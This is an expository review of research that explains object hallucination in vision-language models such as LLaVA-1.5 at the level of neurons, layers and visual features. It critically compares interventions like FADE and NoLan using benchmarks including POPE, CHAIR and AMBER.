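# Neuron-level explanations and suppression of object hallucination in vision-language models

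## Object hallucination, neurons and the measures used

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. It can caption a photograph or answer questions about it, but it sometimes names an object that the photograph does not contain, an error called object hallucination. Several groups have traced this error to particular units inside the model and have tried to reduce it by turning those units down while the model runs. They disagree about which units are responsible, partly over facts and partly because they use the word "neuron" for different things.

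### From image to answer

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual design of these models as a vision encoder, a language model and a network that aligns the two. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA, a well-known open example, in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. Neuron studies usually examine its successor, LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). LLaVA-1.5 is three years old and small next to current systems, but anyone can download its weights and record every unit's activation.

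LLaVA-1.5 takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels. Its vision encoder, CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions, returns a 24 by 24 grid of feature vectors, or 576 in all, according to *Imp* (2024). A small connector then maps each vector to the length of the language model's word vectors. In the original LLaVA, the connector was a single matrix $W$, so that $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's features and $H_v$ the resulting visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network instead. The language model then processes the 576 visual tokens much as it processes the question's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu and colleagues never updated the encoder's weights, so the language model never receives visual information that CLIP misses.

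The model produces its answer one token at a time. If $X_v$ is the image, $X_q$ the question and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i}).$$

Each new token depends on the image, the question and the text the model has already written. That text matters a good deal for hallucination. Once a caption reads "a plate of food with broccoli and a", those words alone make "fork" likely, whether or not the picture contains a fork.

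That caption comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, in which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied older captioning systems. One system mentioned a fork on a plate that had none. To find the source of the error, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict words from the preceding words alone. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model predicted fork, spoon and bowl. The error therefore seemed to come from a language prior, meaning a tendency to predict words based on the statistics of text. The systems that hallucinated more also tended to make errors of this kind.

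Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in four early vision-language models. They used MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked 80 types of object. On average, 42 to 55 percent of the objects a model hallucinated in an image belonged to the ten most frequent types in the collection. In pictures with a dining table, more than half of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten types that most often appear with dining tables. These correlations in the output don't show where in the network the expectation arises.

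### Inside a transformer block

The language model is a transformer, a stack of identical blocks with different weights. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version with seven billion parameters, has 32 of them. Every token position carries a vector up through the stack, a running state to which each block adds twice. In the notation of Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, block $l$ computes

$$\tilde{h}^{(l)} = h^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(h^{(l)}), \qquad h^{(l+1)} = \tilde{h}^{(l)} + \mathrm{FFN}^{(l)}(\tilde{h}^{(l)}).$$

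The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between positions. The second comes from the feed-forward layer (FFN), which processes each position separately. At the position where the model is about to write a word, only attention can bring in information from the visual tokens. The FFN processes what attention has already brought there. Because both contributions are added to the state, a researcher can measure either one on its own or scale it down without changing the rest of the state.

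In older transformers the feed-forward layer was two matrices with a simple threshold between them. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested versions with a third matrix that acts as a gate, found that several worked better, and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". One of these versions, SwiGLU, is now standard in open language models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, write the gated layer as

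$$s = \sigma(x W_{\text{gate}}^{T}), \qquad a = s \odot (x W_{\text{up}}^{T}), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x) = a W_{\text{mem}}^{T},$$

where $x$ is the state that enters the layer, $\sigma$ is the activation function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A neuron is one coordinate of $a$. Written out for neuron $i$,

$$a_i = \sigma(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot u_i), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i a_i m_i,$$

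with $g_i$ and $u_i$ the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $m_i$ the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{mem}}$. So a neuron compares the state with two stored patterns, multiplies the results, and adds the vector $m_i$ to the running state in that amount. Suppressing the neuron means multiplying $a_i$ by a factor below one, or by zero. The layer's other terms stay as they were.

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, count 11,008 neurons in each feed-forward layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, or 352,256 across its 32 blocks. They record a neuron's activation as the output of the activation function, $\sigma(x \cdot g_i)$, whereas Kim and colleagues record the product $a_i$. The two can differ sharply. If $x \cdot u_i$ is close to zero, a neuron adds almost nothing to the state even when $\sigma(x \cdot g_i)$ is large. The product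 $a_i$ can also be negative, which pushes the state away from $m_i$. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, study text questions rather than images and use a third measure, the length of the neuron's output vector relative to that of the whole layer's output. Two groups could therefore rank the same model's neurons differently without either being wrong.

### Four sizes of unit

A neuron in this sense is the smallest unit in the literature, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. That is the reason for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few units out of a very large stock. Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, attach one to the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5. For a visual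 feature $v$ it computes

$$z(v) = \mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} v - b)), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}^{T} z(v) + b.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest of the rest. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{v}$ resemble $v$. This autoencoder has about 65,000 units, many of which respond to recognisable things such as cats or grass. To intervene, the researchers change an entry of $z$ and pass on the resulting $\hat{v}$ in place of $v$.

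Each such unit is a sparse feature, though Lyu and colleagues call them neurons, as does *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). A sparse feature exists only in the autoencoder, not in the original model, and it depends on the images used to train the autoencoder. In both papers, the autoencoder is applied to the vision encoder, which runs before the language model. Findings about sparse features and findings about feed-forward neurons can therefore both be called "neuron-level" even though they describe different units.

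Attention heads are larger units than neurons. Each attention sublayer contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head has its own weights, which determine which positions it draws on and what it copies from them. A component is larger still. It is a whole attention or feed-forward sublayer, and the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 64 of them. Researchers intervene at different scales. Kim and colleagues alter 900 neurons, 100 in each of nine layers. Guo and colleagues multiply the output of one feed-forward layer by 0.4, which turns down all 11,008 of its neurons, both helpful and harmful.

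### Reading a unit and changing it

After the last block, an output layer turns the running state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that same output layer to the state after an earlier block, and so shows which word the state favours at that depth. Guo and colleagues take one reading before a sublayer and another after it, and subtract. For attention and a token $t$ this gives

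$$\Delta_{\text{Attn}}^{(l)}(t) = \mathrm{LM_{head}}(\tilde{h}^{(l)})_t - \mathrm{LM_{head}}(h^{(l)})_t,$$

and the same subtraction works for the feed-forward layer. They then take the gain for the correct answer minus the gain for the wrong one. If the right answer is "no", a positive result means that the sublayer moved the state towards "no" relative to "yes". The method is cheap, but it has a weakness. Training fits the output layer to final states only, and in some models the readings from early layers make no sense. A reading also says nothing about what later layers will do with the state.

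Activation patching tests causes more directly. Suppose a researcher asks a model "Is there a dog in the image?" with a picture of a dog, then with a picture of an empty lawn, and saves the activations from both runs. The researcher then repeats the lawn run but replaces one component's activation with the one from the dog run. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes", that component carried enough information to change the answer. If the answer stays "no", either the component is irrelevant to the question or other parts of the network compensate for the change.

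Zeroing and scaling need only one run. The researcher multiplies a unit's output by a chosen factor and observes how the answers change. Gao and colleagues use factors from 0 to 3, where 1 leaves the model unchanged, and Kim and colleagues use 0 and 2. A strong factor may put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Gao and colleagues suggest this is the likely reason some of their results rise and fall unevenly as the factor grows. Patching carries less of this risk because the copied value comes from a real run.

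Interventions of this kind can show what happens when someone changes a representation, which prediction alone cannot. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) treats a representation that predicts whether a statement is true as a candidate place to intervene. Huang regards a claim about the effect of changing that representation as stronger than a claim that it predicts truth.

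Both sorts of claim need a random-unit control, in which the researcher repeats the procedure on the same number of randomly chosen units. Random neurons already carry some signal. When Gao and colleagues trained classifiers to detect wrong answers to trivia questions in six language models, classifiers on random neurons were right 56 to 68 percent of the time, against 70 to 84 percent for the selected ones. Only the difference can be attributed to the selection. Interventions need the control because any damage to a model may shift its answers, and a damaged model that answers "no" more often will appear to hallucinate less. When Kim and colleagues zeroed 900 random neurons in LLaVA-1.5, its accuracy on questions about absent objects moved from 48.0 to 48.5 percent, so a half-point effect from 900 selected neurons would be no evidence that those neurons matter more than random ones.

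The control also has to resemble the units under test. Lyu and colleagues draw their random sparse features from outside the twenty most active ones, where zeroing is unlikely to have much effect. They also compare against features that are strongly active on every image, which is a better test. Even with a good random control, a larger effect from the selected neurons doesn't show that they uniquely encode the behaviour. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a retest of the work by Gao and colleagues, found that suppressing the selected neurons changed accuracy more than random baselines did, but found no support for unique encoding.

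### Counting hallucinations

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Li and colleagues built it from 500 MSCOCO images with six questions each, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. The absent objects are chosen differently in each of three settings. The random setting uses any objects missing from the image, the popular setting uses the most frequent objects in the dataset, and the adversarial setting uses those that most often appear with the objects in the image, such as a fork when the image shows a plate. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the full benchmark as covering three image datasets in all three settings, for a total of 27,000 questions.

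The correct answer is "yes" for half the questions, so a model that always answers "yes" gets 50 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 66.7. F1 combines precision (the share of its "yes" answers that are right, here one half) with recall (the share of present objects it affirms, here all of them). The original LLaVA answered "yes" to 99 percent of the adversarial questions, and its F1 of 67.0 was barely higher than the score for always answering "yes". LLaVA-1.5 does far better. Guo and colleagues report that, before any intervention, its accuracy on the MSCOCO questions is 88.5 percent in the random setting, 87.2 in the popular and 85.1 in the adversarial.

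Captions need a different measure. Rohrbach and colleagues proposed CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which picks out the objects in a caption and checks them against the objects known to be in the image. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

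Lower is better for both. Neither measures what a caption leaves out, so many papers add recall, here meaning the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) explains that this is to make sure hallucination doesn't fall because content is missing.

Suppose an image shows a dog, a frisbee, grass and a tree. A caption that names a dog, a frisbee and a person has a CHAIR-I of 1/3, because one of its three objects is false. Its recall is 2/4, because it mentions two of the four real objects. A second caption that names only the dog has a CHAIR-I of 0 and a recall of 1/4. If these two captions made up the whole test, CHAIR-S would be 1/2. The second caption gets a perfect CHAIR score even though it describes less of the image, so an intervention that only made a model's captions shorter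 would appear to succeed on both versions of CHAIR.

The scores also depend on which objects are counted. Rohrbach and colleagues count only the 80 MSCOCO object types, which include dogs, frisbees and people but not grass or trees. Under their rules, the two captions would have recalls of 2/2 and 1/2, and an invented tree would not count as a hallucination.

CHAIR scores also depend on how the request is worded. Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. The average caption grew from 64 to 91 words, CHAIR-I rose from 10.5 to 18.8 percent, and CHAIR-S rose from 32.7 to 62.7 percent. Over four phrasings of each test, the standard deviation was 3.2 points for CHAIR-I and 0.8 for the F1 score on POPE, although a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything will be stable under any phrasing. The two kinds of test mostly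 agree about individual objects. Of 1,034 objects that another model, MiniGPT-4, mentioned in captions, it affirmed 961 when asked about them directly and denied the other 73.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines both kinds of test on 1,004 images. It avoids the standard annotated datasets because models have often been trained on them, and its annotators marked all visible objects, including background such as grass and trees. For captions, AMBER has its own version of CHAIR, which is the same fraction as CHAIR-I but averaged over captions, and three other scores. Cover is recall. Hal is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, equivalent to CHAIR-S. For Cog, each image has a list, prepared in advance, of absent objects that a model is likely to hallucinate, and the score is the share of mentioned objects that are on this list. If "person" were on the list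 for the dog picture, the first caption would have a Cog of 1/3.

Averaging over captions gives a different figure from pooling all the objects. For the two dog captions, the average is 1/6, while the pooled value is 1/4 because one of the four objects mentioned is false. The rate per object and the rate per caption can also rank two models in opposite orders. In the results of Wang and colleagues, GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6 percent against 5.5), but more of its captions contained an error (30.7 percent against 23.6). Its captions also covered more of the objects (67.1 percent against 49.4), which gave them more chances to include an error.

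AMBER's yes-or-no questions cover existence, attributes and contact between objects. The existence questions ask only about absent objects, so a model that always answers "no" would get a perfect score on them. For this reason, Wang and colleagues compute accuracy over all the questions together. They also compute precision and recall on the questions whose correct answer is "no", the reverse of POPE, so "recall" for AMBER's yes-or-no questions has a different meaning from recall in POPE or recall for captions.

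### The rival explanations

Guo and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers in the second half of the language model add language priors that can override the information attention has gathered from the image. Lyu and colleagues trace hallucination to an earlier stage, where visual features are active for absent objects or too weak for present ones. Kim and colleagues find neurons that activate when a word has no counterpart in the image, even though the model often still answers as if it had one. Other researchers focus on attention heads, or on pathways that run through many heads and layers, and doubt that any small set of neurons is the right place to look.

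## The view that language priors in feed-forward layers override the image

On this view, a model that hallucinates an object has usually encoded the image well enough. Attention brings the right visual evidence to the position where the model produces its answer, but a feed-forward layer then adds so strong a signal for whatever tends to go with such a scene or sentence that it outweighs the evidence. That would explain why hallucinated objects are so often plausible, like a fork beside broccoli. It also suggests a simple remedy, which is to reduce the layer's contribution.

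### Stored associations and lost answers

The idea that feed-forward layers hold associations comes from work on text-only language models that treats these layers as key-value memories. This description fits the formula for a single neuron, in which the patterns $g_i$ and $u_i$ serve as the key and $m_i$ is the value the neuron writes when the state matches. A neuron whose key matched "plate of food" and whose value raised the score of "fork" would literally be a language prior.

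Such memories prove little by themselves, since a model needs them to produce sensible text. Stronger evidence for the view is that the correct answer often scores higher than a wrong one in the middle layers but lower by the final layer.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM can see?*, found this in captions. They collected objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B had invented while describing 500 MSCOCO images. Then they fed the model the same caption up to the invented word and read the next-word probabilities at every layer. They kept the cases where a correct word was also a likely candidate. When the correct word was more probable than the invented one at some layer, this was mostly in layers 20 to 28, and the invented word overtook it by the final layer. In one example, the probability of the correct word "umbrella" is high from layer 18 and drops sharply from layer 30, around where the invented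 "bird" catches up.

They then removed the image and asked the model for candidates again. The invented word was on the new list 91.05 percent of the time, so the model could usually propose it from the text alone. But that text included the caption so far, which the model had written with access to the image. Many correct words would presumably appear on such a list too, and without their rate, the 91 percent is hard to interpret. The researchers only "speculate" that language priors are the cause.

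An answer can also go from right to wrong with no stored prior involved. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, paired pictures with misleading text in the prompt, such as a picture of a red car with a note that the car is blue. They used only questions that a model could reliably answer when the note agreed with the picture. When LLaVA-1.6-7B failed, it typically favoured the picture in early and middle layers and the note in late ones. Across the layer where the prediction changed most abruptly, 85 percent of failures moved towards the text and 89 percent of successes moved towards the image. Attention could have copied "blue" from the prompt, so a late reversal shows that something overrode the visual evidence but does not identify what.

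### Which sublayer turns against the answer

Guo and colleagues tried to find the sublayer responsible. They worked with LLaVA-1.5-7B and adversarial POPE questions, and first confirmed the drift: on questions the model gets wrong, the correct answer starts out probable and fades in the later layers. For each sublayer they took the change in the logit-lens score of both possible answers, here written $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ for the true answer and $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ for the false one. Their correct-direction metric is the first minus the second:

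$$C = \Delta_{\text{right}} - \Delta_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Suppose the question asks about a dog that isn't in the picture. If a sublayer raises the score of "no" by 2 and that of "yes" by 0.5, then $C = +1.5$, and the sublayer has favored the correct answer. Guo and colleagues summed these values over layers and averaged them over 50 questions.

| | Attention, all layers | Feed-forward, all layers | Feed-forward, layers 16–22 | Feed-forward, layer 18 |
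|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 correct answers | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 | +6.0 |
| 10 wrong answers | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 | −2.4 |

This is the best evidence for the view. Attention pushes the model towards the correct answer by nearly the same amount whether the model ends up right or wrong. The feed-forward layers account for 3.7 of the 4.1 points that separate right answers from wrong ones. The feed-forward difference is even larger within layers 16 to 22, and most of it comes from layer 18 alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that these layers are the source of language priors.

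The first problem is the small sample. An average over ten wrong answers can depend heavily on two or three of them, and there is no measure of spread.

The table also shows a pattern that the theory does not predict. On correct answers, the feed-forward layers contribute +1.7 in total. Layers 16 to 22 alone contribute +8.4, so the other 25 layers must contribute −6.7. Together, those 25 layers therefore count against the right answer when the model is right, yet they contribute +1.5 in favour of the right answer when the model is wrong. Large opposing contributions seem to be normal in this network, so it is risky to pick out one band of layers and call its contribution the prior.

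A more serious problem is that the metric guarantees that some part of the network will contribute less on wrong answers. Each sublayer's contribution is the change in the correct answer's lead across that sublayer, so all the contributions add up to the final lead minus the starting lead. The final lead is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. The informative finding is that feed-forward layers contribute less on wrong answers, while attention does not.

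A layer could show this pattern without carrying any language prior. If layer 18 only turned the evidence gathered so far into a "yes" or a "no", it would score well when that evidence was good and badly when it was misleading, much as in the table. The positive attention score doesn't rule this out, because it measures only how far attention moves "yes" and "no" directly. Attention may also pass on false evidence of a dog that affects the answer only after a feed-forward layer has processed it.

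*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this other reading. The researchers used activation patching on 1,000 adversarial POPE questions in each of five models. They added heavy noise to the visual tokens, restored one component at a time to its clean value, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. The components that mattered more on correct answers, which they call the visual grounding pathway, were mostly in the middle and later layers. Restoring one of these moved the model towards the truth on correct answers, by an average of 0.13 to 1.59 depending on the model, but away from it on hallucinated answers, by 0.07 to 1.08. The components they tie to hallucination were mainly in the early layers and at the two ends of the network.

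Part of that reversal also follows from the set-up, since a component that helps restore the model's usual answer will do so even when that answer is wrong. But the noise was in the image and the question text stayed intact, so the restored components brought back the effect of the image. In the hallucinated cases, that effect favoured the invented object. A swing from +8.4 to −3.5 in mid-to-late layers could arise in the same way.

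A more direct test of the language prior would be to give the model the question without the image. If layer 18 carries the prior, it should still push towards the same wrong answer. Guo and colleagues do not report this test.

### Turning the layer down

Their intervention, FADE (FFN Attenuation for Decoding), leaves attention alone and shrinks the feed-forward output of a chosen layer:

$$h^{(l+1)} = \tilde{h}^{(l)} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{FFN}^{(l)}(\tilde{h}^{(l)}).$$

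The feed-forward layer's output is multiplied by $1 - \alpha$, so $\alpha = 0$ leaves it unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ removes it. Suppose attention contributes +2 towards the correct answer and the feed-forward layer contributes −3. The sum is −1, and the model answers wrongly. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the layer contributes $0.4 \times (-3) = -1.2$, so the sum becomes +0.8 and the model answers correctly. Any $\alpha$ above 1/3 makes the sum positive.

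The same operation can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If attention contributes −1 and the feed-forward layer +3, the correct answer leads by 2 points. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the lead shrinks to 0.2, and at 0.7 the model gives the wrong answer. FADE cannot distinguish the two cases, so it helps only if, when the scores are close, the layer favors the wrong answer more often than the right one. These simplified sums also omit the later layers, which would respond to the altered state.

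Guo and colleagues tested FADE on three models of the same size, LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2 and InstructBLIP. The POPE figures below are averages over nine settings, which combine three types of question (random, popular and adversarial) with three image collections (MSCOCO, A-OKVQA and GQA). They also report results for two of the three models on MME, a broader benchmark with ten perception subtasks.

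| Model | POPE accuracy | POPE F1 | MME perception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.1 → 86.1 | 86.0 → 86.3 | 1505.7 → 1519.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 83.8 → 83.9 | 83.9 → 84.0 | 1459.5 → 1463.7 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 82.1 → 82.4 | 82.5 → 82.7 | not reported |

These effects are small, and they come from the best settings that Guo and colleagues found on the same benchmarks, which makes gains of this size look better than they are. On LLaVA-1.5, the F1 score rises but accuracy stays the same. The model may be answering "yes" more often, which can raise F1 without improving accuracy.

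Half the questions in POPE concern objects that are present, so accuracy $A$ and F1 $F$ together determine how often the model says "yes" to each kind of question. If $r$ is the share of present objects that it affirms and $f$ the share of absent ones, then

$$r = \frac{F(1-A)}{1-F}, \qquad f = r + 1 - 2A.$$

For the adversarial questions and LLaVA-1.5, the published scores imply these rates:

| Images | Accuracy | F1 | Says "yes" to present objects | Says "yes" to absent objects |
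|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 85.1 → 85.2 | 84.2 → 84.6 | 79% → 81% | 9% → 11% |
| A-OKVQA | 80.4 → 79.5 | 81.8 → 81.4 | 88% → 90% | 27% → 31% |
| GQA | 81.5 → 81.1 | 82.3 → 82.5 | 86% → 89% | 23% → 27% |

With FADE, LLaVA-1.5 says "yes" more often for both present and absent objects, so it misses fewer real objects but hallucinates slightly more. The same happens in the random and popular settings, though the increases there are often small enough for rounding to matter. InstructBLIP is a partial exception, since its "yes" rate for absent objects falls by about a percentage point on adversarial A-OKVQA questions. But the whole analysis rests on LLaVA-1.5, and damping the supposed source of that model's language priors does not reduce its hallucinations on POPE; if anything, layer 18 was making "yes" answers less likely.

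By the same arithmetic, about seven in ten of the model's errors before any intervention on the adversarial MSCOCO questions are objects it missed. Guo and colleagues describe their ten wrong answers as hallucinations, but the table separates only right answers from wrong ones, and some of the ten may well have been misses.

Captioning results support the view better. Switching off layer 20 entirely lowers CHAIR-S for LLaVA-1.5 from 49.8 to 46.6 percent, though recall also drops somewhat. But layer 20 is not the layer that stood out in the analysis. Switching off layer 18 raises CHAIR-S to 54.0 percent, and switching off layer 16 raises it to 60.0 percent.

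Results for single layers on POPE are just as uneven. At $\alpha = 0.5$, damping layer 17, 19, 20 or 22 lowers the average F1, although all four are in the band that supposedly causes hallucinations. Damping layer 14, outside the band, raises F1 almost as much as damping layer 18 (86.20 against 86.22, from a baseline of 85.97). Some of this unevenness is compatible with the theory, since layer 18 supplied most of the band's push on wrong answers. Still, a layer's measured contribution is a poor guide to the effect of damping it.

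The best strength also depends heavily on the task. For LLaVA-1.5, Guo and colleagues use 0.6 at layer 18 for POPE, 1.0 at layer 20 for CHAIR and 0.02 at layer 17 for MME. The MME setting leaves 98 percent of the layer's output in place. At layer 18, a strength of 0.5 lowers the MME perception score by 74 points, so other questions depend on what the layer adds. For mPLUG-Owl2, the best MME setting is in layer 1, far from the middle of the network. The MME gains have little to do with invented objects. Of the 13.3 points that LLaVA-1.5 gains, 10 come from counting and position, while its score on the existence of objects stays at 190 and that of mPLUG-Owl2 at 185.

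FADE raises the time per POPE question only from 118 to 122 milliseconds and needs no extra memory. Visual contrastive decoding, a rival method that runs the model a second time on a distorted image, takes 285 milliseconds.

### When knowledge and picture conflict

It is hard to test the theory with hallucinated objects because nobody knows in advance what the prior is. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, avoided this problem by pairing images of absurd scenes with unfinished sentences whose obvious ending is the prior. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the text reads "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gives "moon" a probability of 78 percent. With the picture, "moon" drops to 17 percent and "sun" gets 26 percent.

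They applied the logit lens to the output of each sublayer on more than 430 such examples, in LLaVA-NeXT and in Gemma3-12B. Attention sublayers tended to favour the word that fitted the picture, and in LLaVA-NeXT this tendency grew from about layer 15 of 32. Feed-forward layers more often favoured the word that fitted common knowledge, most strongly at the final layer. Guo and colleagues propose the same split between attention and feed-forward layers, and in these examples the researchers knew which answer reflected the prior.

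Although the feed-forward layers favoured stored knowledge, the visual word usually prevailed when the image was present. The commonsense word ranked above it in only 27 percent of cases for LLaVA-NeXT and 24 percent for Gemma3. When Ortu and colleagues intervened on the last three feed-forward layers, the answers hardly changed, while intervening on selected attention heads changed them a great deal. They conclude that attention mainly settles the conflict.

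A later study found larger effects from feed-forward layers, though only in some models. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the object was in the picture or what colour it usually is. They used patching to select the feed-forward layers that affected which colour the model chose, then zeroed the output of those layers at the last position. This flipped 11 to 74 percent of the answers based on knowledge, and at most 1.4 percent of those based on the image. The highest figure, 74 percent, came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, while the figures for LLaVA-NeXT and the two PaliGemma models never passed 24 percent. In every model, removing selected attention heads had a larger effect. Lietzow and colleagues describe the feed-forward layers as amplifying knowledge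 that attention has already retrieved.

That is a causal role, and probably the strongest result in favour of a modest version of the view. But in the flipped cases the question had asked for general knowledge, so the prior was the right answer, unlike in hallucination. Showing that feed-forward layers help to recall that strawberries are red does not show that they make a model report a strawberry that is absent from a picture of a fruit bowl.

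*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the prior overrode the image in counting tests. The tests used pairs of images from the VLMBias benchmark, in which the second image is edited to change the correct count. For example, an ostrich has two legs in one image and three in the other, and the model is asked how many legs it has. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of 197 normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal states could still often recover the true count. In about half of the failures where the model gave the familiar count, a classifier assigned the true count more than 50 percent probability at some reliable middle layer.

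They then copied the final-position state from the edited image's run into the normal image's run, one layer at a time, to see where the edit began to affect the answer. The largest jump came within layer 27 of 36. The attention step added 0.160 to the edited count's lead over the familiar one, and the feed-forward step added −0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. So this feed-forward layer did not erase the evidence that attention had just added. The test cannot rule out a prior, because a push towards "two" that was equally strong in both runs, as a fixed expectation about ostriches might be, would cancel out of the comparison. It does show that, in this model, the visual evidence gains most of its influence at a very late attention step.

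### Encoder or decoder

A broader version of the claim blames the language model rather than the vision encoder, without singling out the feed-forward layers. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this version in two steps on the random MSCOCO questions in POPE.

They first tested LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, CLIP, by itself on the questions that the full model got wrong. They used CLIP to measure how well each image matched the phrase "A photo of a [object]" and decided from the result whether the object was there. CLIP was right 83.01 percent of the time, with a precision of 83.71 and a recall of 98.33. They conclude that the encoder can detect the objects and that the errors arise later in the model.

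The scores do not support that conclusion for invented objects. Accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about 82 percent of these errors concerned objects that were in the picture but that LLaVA-1.5 had missed. The other 18 percent were hallucinations in the usual sense. CLIP, the image encoder, did well on the missed objects but was right on only about 15 percent of the hallucinations. A detector that answered "present" to every question would have scored 82 percent, one point less than CLIP. One similarity score for a whole image is a crude measure of what the encoder passes on, so this result does not prove that the encoder is to blame, but it gives no reason to rule the encoder out.

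In the second step, they compared the model's next-word probabilities with and without the image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, averaged 1.20 on questions the model got right and 0.46 on those it got wrong, so the image changed the output less when the answer was wrong. A dominant language prior would explain this, but a weak or ambiguous visual signal would explain it equally well, because it would also leave the output close to what the text alone suggests.

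Their method, NoLan, subtracts the text-only prediction. If $\ell_m$ holds the scores for each possible next word with the image and $\ell_u$ the scores without it, the model samples from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left[\ell_m + \alpha(\ell_m - \ell_u)\right].$$

Suppose "whale" scores 5 with or without the image, while "bear" scores 4.5 with it and 2 without. At $\alpha = 1$ the new scores are $2 \times 5 - 5 = 5$ for "whale" and $2 \times 4.5 - 2 = 7$ for "bear", so "bear" now ranks higher because its score depends more on the image. A second version increases $\alpha$ when the distributions with and without the image are close, on the assumption that hallucination is more likely in such cases.

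That version raises the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 on the MSCOCO questions from 83.3 to 87.1 percent in the random setting and from 79.0 to 83.8 percent in the adversarial one. These gains are far larger than those of FADE, but the baselines differ. Ren and colleagues start from a model that samples each word according to its probability. Guo and colleagues always take the most probable word, and without any intervention they report 88.5 and 85.1 percent, better than NoLan in both settings. Part of NoLan's advantage over plain sampling may come from doubling $\ell_m$, which makes the top word a more likely choice even if the subtracted scores contribute nothing. The method also works on the final output, so it couldn't show where in the network a prior comes from even if removing one produced all the gains.

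### Whole layers and single neurons

FADE scales a whole layer at once, so its results don't identify individual neurons. *HIME* (2026) takes a related approach, editing feed-forward weights in advance by an amount that depends on how prone each layer seems to be to hallucination. It lowers hallucination in LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, but it too chooses where to edit by layer rather than by neuron.

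Studies that do select individual feed-forward neurons in these models have looked for something other than language priors. The neurons that Kim and colleagues found respond to words with no counterpart in the image, which makes them closer to mismatch detectors than to priors. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes a small number of feed-forward neurons whose removal leaves the language model unable to understand or write properly. If zeroing candidate prior neurons reduces hallucination, the drop could therefore be a by-product of general damage to the model.

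No published study seems to have isolated single neurons in feed-forward layers that carry a language prior about objects, though the search looks feasible. A candidate neuron would be active on the text alone, and its output vector would favour the expected object. Silencing it would reduce hallucinations of that object more than silencing an equally active neuron from the same layer. Until someone finds such neurons, the claim that priors in feed-forward layers override the image applies only to whole layers, and for LLaVA-1.5 it is based on ten wrong answers.

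## The view that faulty visual features are responsible

According to the opposite view, the error arises before the language model. If CLIP's features for a picture of a sheep already resemble its features for a dog, then "dog" is a reasonable output for the language model to produce. Changing the language model's feed-forward layers would then correct the output but not its cause. It would be better to correct the image representation, ideally by reducing the activation of the few units that represent the absent dog.

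### Signs of a fault in the encoder

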